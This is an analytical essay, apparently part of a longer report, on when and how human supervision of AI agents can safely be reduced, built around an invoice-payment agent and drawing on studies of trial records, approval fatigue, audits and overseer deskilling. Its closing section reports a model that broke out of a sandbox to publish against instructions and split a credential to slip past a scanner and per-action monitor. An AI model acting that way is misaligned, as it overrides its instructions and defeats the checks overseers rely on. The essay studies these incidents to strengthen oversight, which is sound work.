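| Clean trials | Time to collect them at 40 invoices a day | Highest failure rate still open | Chance of a failure in the next 10,000 invoices at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 25.9% | Nearly 100% |
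| 300 | 7.5 working days | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 0.03% | 95% |
| 300,000 | 30 years | 0.001% | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 300 years | 0.0001% | 1% |

A company that wants at most a 1 per cent chance of a wrong payment in a year of 10,000 invoices needs an agent with a failure rate of about one in a million. Confirming that rate takes about three million invoices without a wrong payment. A hundred agents with the same policy could process that many in three years, if neither the agents nor the fraudsters changed in the meantime.

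The last two columns give the worst rate that fits the record, not a prediction. Taneja and Weber calculate that if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, an agent that has completed ten trials without a failure has a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh. By the same method, an agent that has gone a year without a failure has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next year. That is lower than 95 per cent, but still too high to justify leaving the agent alone with irreversible payments.

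Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90 per cent confidence that a simulated robot fails less than 5 per cent of the time takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 invoices came from ten suppliers and the agent treats all invoices from a supplier alike, they are closer to ten trials than to 300. A learning agent also changes with every answer it gets, so earlier versions of the agent produced part of its record.

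Letting an agent try again after a failure weakens the test further. Under Taneja and Weber's rule, an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row to show a failure rate below 5 per cent, and any rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time needs 392 approval requests on average to get such a run, and they present this as a drawback of the rule. But it also means that such an agent is certain to pass eventually. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time passes after about 5,000 requests on average.

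Some statistical methods remain valid when the data are checked repeatedly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies one to the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers haven't seen yet. The method computes an upper limit on this chance after each trial. The true value probably never exceeds the limit during the test, so testers can stop as soon as the limit falls below their threshold.

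### Trials in which the mentor helped

These calculations assume that the agent worked alone. Suppose instead that it asked the accountant about 500 of the year's 10,000 invoices and made no errors on the other 9,500. The record provides a good deal of evidence about the kinds of invoice the agent didn't ask about, but none about what it would have done with the 500, which were presumably the hardest. If the agent would have got a tenth of those wrong, the accountant prevented 50 wrong payments.

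The same applies if every payment needs the mentor's approval. An agent that proposes 50 payments to thieves, all of which she stops, has a perfect record of outcomes. Taneja and Weber accept that a clean record under review may reflect the mentor's judgment rather than the agent's, and they know of no way to tell which from the record alone.

Help can also change the cases that follow. If the accountant corrects a supplier's bank details in March, the agent may handle that supplier's invoices correctly for the rest of the year, and nobody can tell from those invoices what it would have done with the wrong details. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, therefore distinguish between reviewing only finished work, where testers can reuse saved runs to compare review rules, and stepping in during the work, where testers have to run or simulate the agent again under each rule.

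### What to count

One remedy is to count the accountant's corrections as well as the final outcomes. Suppose she corrected six of the agent's 300 proposals before any money moved. The final outcomes contain no errors, but the agent was wrong about 2 per cent of the time, which would mean around 200 errors a year without her. These near misses are far more common than disasters, so they give useful information much sooner.

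When the accountant corrects the agent less often, the agent may be improving, or she may have stopped looking closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents and then surveyed 115. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about these requests over time, and nearly as many watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether the time a person spends on each review drops while the approval rate stays the same. The company could also put a few known forgeries in the accountant's queue and count how many she stops.

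The company must also choose between one record for all the agent's work and a separate record for each type of task. A single record can hide a serious weakness. If the agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 invoices, all of them among the 100 with a changed account number, its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent even though it gets half of those 100 wrong. Separate records would show this, but each type of task then needs enough trials of its own, and a rare type may never get them. Separate records also give the agent more chances to pass by luck. If it fails at exactly the permitted rate on each of 100 task types, it will pass a 95 per cent test on about five of them at the first attempt.

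Ordinary work is also a poor test of unusual conditions. If one invoice in 200 carries a thief's account number, a run of 300 invoices has a 22 per cent chance of containing none. A tester can add forged letterheads, changed accounts and a simulated bank merger to get more evidence per trial about the cases that matter most. These additions cover only the frauds the tester thought of. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also recommends repeating tests over time, because conditions drift from those in which the agent did well.

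### Running the agent without help

The most direct way to find out what the agent would do alone is to turn off its questions and hold back its actions. The accountant handles every invoice as if the agent didn't exist, the agent records what it would have done, and someone compares the two. She should decide before she sees the agent's choice, or she may just agree with it. The agent can't cause a loss during such a trial, and the comparison includes the 500 invoices it would normally have asked about.

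During the trial, the agent saves the mentor no work. Comparing the agent's decisions with ones she made in the past takes less of her time, but it is a fair test only if the agent hasn't learned from the same records. Some disagreements will be harmless, such as when she holds an invoice that the agent would have rejected.

A more serious limit is that the agent sees each invoice in a state created by the accountant's decisions, so the trial tests only single decisions. It doesn't show how the agent copes with the results of its own mistakes. Imitation learning was weak at this in the kart game.

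*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) tested a simulated agent on records of a business process. The agent learned from the earliest 80 per cent of cases and then worked through the rest. As the researchers let it act alone more often, human interventions fell from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, and the share of cases it completed safely fell from 56 to 45 per cent.

How much supervision an agent needs depends partly on whether the right cases reach the mentor, so Chatrath and colleagues judge the agent and its reviewer together. If an agent handles 90 per cent of invoices alone and gets 99.9 per cent of those right, and an accountant handles the rest and gets 99 per cent right, the pair is right 99.81 per cent of the time. Their procedure uses one set of cases to find the rule that reaches a target accuracy with the least review, then fixes that rule and tests it on new cases. If the rule fails, nobody may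 adjust it and retest it on the same cases.

They applied this to 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent, so they would rank about equally on accuracy alone. But for system and reviewer together to reach 76 per cent accuracy, a human had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Cases went to review when the system stated low confidence, so a system needed less help if its stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. The calculation used an assumed accuracy for the human reviewer, and 76 per cent is far below an acceptable level for payments.

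### Reducing supervision in steps

Since no practical test can show that an agent is safe without supervision, a company can reduce supervision gradually and monitor how the agent behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* endorses this approach, in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) of the company Pheo describe in detail how an agent could move between such steps. They published this framework before their paper on clean records. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so it could pay regular suppliers by itself but still need approval to pay new ones.

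| Stage | What the agent may do | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch the human work, without producing anything | Guides the agent |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Propose actions | Approves each action before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Act alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in when something unusual happens |

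To leave the observation stage, the agent needs only a human's authorization. To move up from either of the next two stages, it must meet four conditions:

1. The human corrected a smaller share of its outputs in the latest batch than three batches earlier.
2. That share is below a set limit.
3. If the company has a validated quality score, enough of the outputs reach an acceptable level.
4. A human has explicitly authorized the promotion.

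The system automatically demotes a skill when the share of corrected outputs gets too high or when the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. To move up again, the agent has to meet all the conditions and get a new authorization. This asymmetry is sensible because waiting for a person to approve a demotion would prolong a failure, while a mistaken demotion takes up only some of the accountant's time.

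The conditions need more work. Read literally, the first blocks an agent that has never needed a correction, because its share of corrected outputs can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja also don't say how large a batch should be, and 50 outputs without a correction still leave open a failure rate of 5.8 per cent. At the autonomous stage, the accountant sees few of the agent's actions, and errors she misses can't trigger a demotion because they never count as corrections. Catching them then depends on automatic monitors, or on audits of actions the agent didn't ask about.

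The only test so far was a small pilot that used 40 to 60 prompts in each part and a language model to score the answers. When requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and the score for giving practical next steps was 0.770. After the system switched to a different way of generating answers, the average was 0.957 and the next-steps score was 0.905. This suggests that automatic scoring can detect some declines in quality, but Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals and no human check of the scores. Nobody has tested whether the promotion rule selects agents that are safe to trust, or whether demotion comes early enough to prevent harm.

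*Soei* (2026) proposes similar levels for coding agents, and proposes automatically demoting an agent if, for example, a model upgrade makes its results worse. An upgrade is a good reason to start the count again, because the old record describes a different model.

In their later paper, Taneja and Weber replace the fixed number of approvals with one that depends on the action's risk. Under their proposed settings, an agent needs 29 clean approvals in a row before it may edit documentation on its own, and 149 before it may change a program's business logic. For 13 kinds of action, including deleting a repository and changing access rights, no number is enough, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable." By that standard, the payment agent might be allowed to hold invoices on its own, but it would always need approval to send money to a new account.

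### What users do in practice

Most people who reduce supervision follow no such procedure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks for approval of each action. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

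Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The figures show that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but not that the new style is as safe as the old one. Anthropic counted interruptions, not the errors users missed, and a 9 per cent interruption rate could mean careful monitoring or an agent that goes wrong more often. The researchers mention that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee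 AI systems, participants described staying active in an exchange without thinking much about its content, so the amount of interaction is weak evidence of good oversight.

Software is also an unusually easy case, as the Anthropic study acknowledges, because people can test code before they release it. The accountant can't test a payment before sending it.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, but the researchers couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards.

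*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompts gave users too little information to judge the action. Calculating how much riskier automatic approval is would also require knowing how many sessions ended well with and without it.

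### The case for asking less

If the agent gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, reviewing every invoice costs at least four times what it saves, at the earlier prices of $2 per check and $500 per wrong payment. A company that can absorb these errors is right to stop reviewing every invoice, and the accountant can spend the time on suppliers she has never dealt with.

Checking everything may also be less safe than it looks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests and that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may have been fine. Yan (2026) tested this kind of supervision more directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* People without a software background supervised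 a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of those seven actions. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve an automated decision may provide only "a veneer of human oversight".

Suppose the accountant checks all 400 invoices in a day and notices 60 per cent of the fraudulent ones. If an asking rule instead sent her 40 invoices that included 80 per cent of the frauds, and she noticed 95 per cent of those, she would stop 76 per cent of all frauds with a tenth of the checks. This depends on the rule selecting most of the frauds and on her being more careful when she has fewer invoices to check. Yan's results cast doubt on the second condition. Another group of participants set general rules in advance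 and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts didn't make these people stricter, although the stakes were imaginary and some of the actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic had a separate model screen risky actions in place of the user. In the company's tests, the model blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic considers the change a clear improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step back for anyone who had been reading each request carefully.

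## What is lost when supervision ends

"Ending supervision" can describe three arrangements, and the guarantees about self-sufficient agents apply to only one of them. Anthropic's screening model took over most approvals, but a user could still watch the session and stop the agent. A company might go further and release its accountant from supervision altogether.

In the mildest arrangement, which Plaut and colleagues call self-sufficiency, the payment agent rarely asks, but the accountant stays on call at every step. In the million-step example, the agent makes random queries 3.2 per cent of the time throughout, so about as many fall in the last 10,000 steps as in the first 10,000.

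The company could also let the accountant go and freeze the agent, which would keep working but stop learning. Or it could let her go while the agent keeps learning from other feedback, such as complaints from suppliers. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe learns only from the mentor's answers, so losing the mentor would have the same effect as freezing it.

Suppose the mentor leaves halfway through the million-step run, when the agent's leading candidate policy pays invoices up to $5,020, though she would hold anything above $5,000. If amounts are spread evenly up to $20,000, one invoice in 1,000 falls between those two limits, and the agent pays about 500 of them in the second half of the run. Each adds a risk of up to 0.001, for a total of up to 0.5, compared with a bound of 0.16 for the whole run with a mentor. If she had stayed, a random query would have exposed the mistake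 after about 32 such invoices on average.

| | Mentor on call | Mentor gone, agent frozen | Mentor gone, agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in new situations | Yes, if the agent asks | No | No |
| Response to a changed world | Learns from new answers | None | Learns from whatever feedback remains |
| Value of earlier tests | Falls as the agent changes, but her answers reveal new errors | Lasts while the inputs stay similar | Falls as the agent changes, with nobody checking |
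| Do the theorems apply? | Yes, under their assumptions | No | No |

### What the mentor was providing

The most obvious loss is the mentor's answers in new situations. The frozen agent's distance check can still flag an invoice as unfamiliar, but nobody responds, so the agent needs a default action. If 3 per cent of invoices are unfamiliar and the agent holds them all, 300 will have built up after a year with nobody to release them. If it pays them, it acts without guidance in the cases the check was designed to catch.

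The company also loses a way to notice change. Suppose thieves begin forging letterheads in June, and the agent's error rate rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent. If the accountant checks one invoice in 100 at random, she looks at about 50 in the next six months and has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Without her checks, the company has to wait for a supplier to complain.

The agent can change too, through further learning or an upgrade to its underlying model, which makes its earlier record a poor guide to its later behaviour. An agent may also behave differently when no one is observing it.

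An agent that is still learning also loses its source of corrections. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and can ask an accountant about them. When the accountant answers "hold", the agent learns what it should have done, whereas a complaint from a supplier shows only that something went wrong. If a thief invents a supplier and sends an invoice for goods nobody ordered, there won't even be a complaint, because no real supplier is waiting for the money.

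### Replacing the human with a model of her

One response is to train a model on the mentor's decisions and let it supervise after she leaves. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in three stages with agents learning to play Atari games by trial and error.

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
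2. The researchers trained a second model, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions about what to block. They set its threshold so that it would rather block some safe actions than let a catastrophe through.
3. The person retired. The Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed, while the agent went on learning.

Losing a game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. All of them could be avoided at the last moment, so the person supervising needed no skill at the game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

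| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames. This happened because the Blocker was incomplete and the agent could score more by getting past it. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent scores more than on the second. The Blocker recognized the usual ways of dying, but as the agent explored, it could find others that looked different from anything in the Blocker's training data, and the extra points then reinforced them.

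An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. A test at 10 million frames would have missed this failure, because the agent hadn't yet learned to do this.

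The researchers then had to watch recordings to find out what had happened, spend 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and retrain it. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The correction took very little work, but someone had to notice the problem first, and the deaths before then were harmless only because they happened in a game.

Learning and frozen agents can be compared in Pong, where Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe, whether or not the Blocker stopped it.

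| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per 1,000 games, still learning | Attempts per 1,000 games, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

The researchers attribute most of this to forgetting. Once the agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it seldom experiences the penalty, and further training can erase the lesson. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. In another test, agents received a large penalty for catastrophes but had no Blocker to prevent them, and they never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games.

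Freezing therefore helped in Pong, where the rules and the opponent are the same in every game, but a frozen payment agent would face thieves who change their methods. The Pong Blocker was also more robust than the one for Road Runner. It stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out catastrophes. Its task was much easier because danger in Pong had a simple, fixed definition.

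### How long the human has to watch

The researchers also estimated how much human time this method needs by multiplying the time to judge one observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours.

This number is much larger when the agent behaves well. After the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of human time. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

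A payment agent that makes 10,000 proposals a year, one of them dangerous, would take 120 years to produce 120 dangerous examples. Invented forgeries would provide examples faster, but they would miss the same cases that tests of the agent miss.

Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the human take breaks while the agent was far from danger. The rule for calling the human back would have to detect every new kind of catastrophe. An agent's rule for when to ask questions faces the same difficulty. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training robots, automates more of the supervision. A learned model decides when to take over from the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, but a human can still take over as a safety backstop.

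### Consulting a human about a random few decisions

Paul Christiano proposed a way to keep a person involved at very low cost. In 2016, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute listed a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project on "Counterfactual Human Oversight", as Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reported. His original post, available as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, describes the procedure. Each time the system needs human feedback, it does the following:

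1. It draws a random number that selects this decision for consultation with a small probability, for example 0.001 per cent.
2. If the draw selects the decision, a human receives the context and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has acted.
3. Whether or not the draw selects the decision, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

The "counterfactual" part is the answer the human would have given when nobody asks her. The accountant would influence every payment through predictions of her judgement, but she would look at very few payments herself. If one payment agent consulted her on 0.001 per cent of its decisions, she would hear from it about once every ten years. At the same rate, a thousand machines each making 1,000 decisions a day would together send her ten a day, and she could spend an hour on some of them.

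Christiano saw the extra time to decide as an advantage over ordinary supervision, since people make mistakes when they decide quickly. He also thought a group could decide in place of one person, in an extreme case by democratic vote. If the system predicts people's decisions very well, any failure must come from either a rare wrong prediction or a decision that people would also have got wrong.

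He gave two reasons for never letting the probability reach zero. A human who steps in once a century may forget what she is supposed to do, and the system needs some of her real answers in order to predict the others. He thought keeping people in practice would require very little, because one person could review a few decisions a day drawn from thousands of machines. A sophisticated system could also learn much about her from other sources. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan to drop them.

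The scheme depends on the agent's cooperation. Christiano acknowledged that, under any form of oversight, a flexible system that wanted to exclude people would have many opportunities to do so. Designers would have to remove either those opportunities or the motive.

### Training once, or continuing to check

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compared this proposal with the usual way of building a learning system, in which developers collect labelled examples, train the system and deploy it. That can fail if the world changes afterwards or if the examples contain an accidental pattern. Suppose every genuine change of account in last year's records arrived by post and every fraudulent one by email. The agent may learn to trust letters, which would work until a fraudulent request arrived by post.

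With random checks during deployment, any decision can become a training example, and decisions are selected for checking only after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions will be checked, it can't treat them differently from the rest. The checked decisions are then a fair sample, so good average performance on them is evidence of good average performance overall. Some of the thief's letters would eventually be checked, and the agent could learn from the accountant's answers.

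Checking a sample deals with a real weakness of training once and deploying, but even a fair sample may not include a rare error. An error in the sample is also found only when someone checks it, which in Christiano's version can happen long after the money has gone. He expected that less demanding methods would usually be enough and was mainly interested in whether any practical method would still work for very powerful systems.

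### How many failures pass before an audit finds one

In an audit, the supervisor checks a randomly chosen action that the agent didn't ask about. Suppose the accountant audits 1 per cent of payments and always recognizes a bad one. Each bad payment then has a 1 in 100 chance of being checked. On average, the first bad payment she finds is the hundredth to occur, whatever the failure rate, though a lower rate means it takes longer to find.

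| Failure rate | Average number of failures up to the first one found | Average time at 40 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 25 working days |
| 1% | 100 | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 years |

Luck greatly affects how soon she finds a failure. She has an even chance of finding at least one of the first 69, but about a 5 per cent chance of missing all of the first 298. At the 0.001 per cent audit rate in Christiano's example, the first failure found would be, on average, the 100,000th. His system might make fewer mistakes because it tries to predict her judgement, but audits would be very slow to reveal those it did make.

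A hundred failures may be acceptable if the company can repair them. If the agent has been recording train tickets under the wrong tax code, an accountant who finds one error in an audit can search the records for the others and correct them in an afternoon. But if the agent has sent 100 payments of $500 to thieves, finding one of the payments doesn't recover the $50,000.

Auditing more often reduces the number of failures but can't prevent the first. If the accountant audits 10 per cent of invoices, she checks 1,000 a year, and the first failure she catches is on average the tenth to occur. Even if she checks every payment the day after the agent makes it, one will have gone to a thief before she finds the problem. She could instead audit half of the 100 invoices a year with changed account numbers, and the first such failure she caught would on average be the second. But she could do those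 50 checks just as easily before the agent pays. Irreversible actions need approval in advance, because an audit comes too late to stop them.

Christiano later gave this distinction a more formal basis in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but continued retraining brings it back. The target is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, that grows in proportion to

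ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can lose and k is the number of decisions before retraining on a new one can take effect. Suppose a bad payment costs at most $500 and retraining takes a day, or 40 invoices. Then ρ × k is $20,000, which a large company can absorb. If a single payment could lose the company's entire $5 million, ρ × k is $200 million, and the bound guarantees nothing.

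Even in the low-stakes case, the argument for neural networks is partly informal. The standard proof applies only to simpler, convex learning problems, and Christiano gives reasons to expect similar behaviour from neural networks but doesn't prove it. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if people can't understand what the system is doing. Auditing more decisions doesn't help if the auditor can't recognize a bad one.

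### The mentor's own skill

Audits, approvals and answers all depend on a person who still knows the work. The most discussed evidence that automation can erode this knowledge comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

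The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and practised for almost 28 years on average, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it.

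Other explanations remain possible because nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI. After Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors were busier, and the patients may have differed. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to more typical results after a good spell.

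The examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier, although randomized trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some skill. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous, and the average number found hardly changed.

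In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

If the whole drop in the Polish study were a loss of skill, the doctors would have lost about a fifth of their ability to find adenomas. An accountant who missed a fifth of the bad payments she audited would find the 125th failure on average instead of the hundredth. Mistakes in her answers to the agent could be worse, because it would act on them immediately and might reuse them in similar cases. However, the doctors still did every examination themselves, with AI as an aid. A mentor who answers a few questions a week gets much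 less practice, and the study didn't test anyone in that position.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." They draw on an effect that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they are needed.

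This conflicts with Christiano's view that keeping people in practice is a weak requirement. He imagined a person who thinks carefully about a few decisions each day. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face a stream of approvals and judge them quickly, for example by taking a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is correct. Both could be right about the people they have in mind. An accountant who spends an hour investigating one payment is practising her profession, but she gets little practice at it from clicking "approve" 40 times.

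Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose developers train an agent on its users' approvals. A tired user approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training makes the agent produce more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. The paper cites research on flattery by chatbots and overreliance on automation to support several steps in this loop, but it doesn't demonstrate the whole loop in a deployed agent.

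Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and giving the reviewer's role to someone who does not benefit from approval. The accountant could process all the invoices herself one day a month, which would come to 480 invoices a year, or about 5 per cent of the total. The agent could also be tested without help on those days. Nobody has tested how much practice would be enough.

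Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a page of results is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The second is that agents could explain themselves better. They agree this would help, but tired people may not read the explanations closely, and the explanations can be wrong. The third is that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that this relies on future advances, and that training on user preferences can't replace oversight if users prefer answers that make them less critical. The reply about adaptation is the weakest because it relies heavily on people's own reports and on early studies.

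### Bringing supervision back

A company that discovers a problem can restore supervision if it has kept the means to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which the company had given some of its staff access to a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had gone through the company's existing evaluations, but in monitored internal use it did things those evaluations hadn't captured.

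In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, found one, and posted its method publicly. Earlier models had given up at such barriers, so their good behaviour had partly reflected a lack of persistence.

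In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled it while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that judged actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it could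 run.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is a short period, and OpenAI could report only what it had noticed. The replays also couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and the company published no failure rates. The case is better evidence for keeping people involved than for the new safeguards. OpenAI found the failures because it had limited the model's use and was still monitoring it, and could pause access because it still controlled the model.

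Pausing the model didn't undo everything it had done. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of record-breaking entries later cited it. That did little harm in a contest about training speed. If the model had published a customer's medical records, closing the page just as quickly wouldn't have undone the disclosure.

A stop button also does little good if the supervisor doesn't know when to press it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. A nominal supervisor without the time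 and authority to act may mainly end up taking the blame.

If the payment company's accountant had left two years ago, its managers could still switch the agent off within a minute of discovering a fraud. But about 800 invoices would arrive over the next month, and someone would have to decide which to pay, using records the agent had kept for two years and without the accountant's knowledge of which suppliers had really changed banks.
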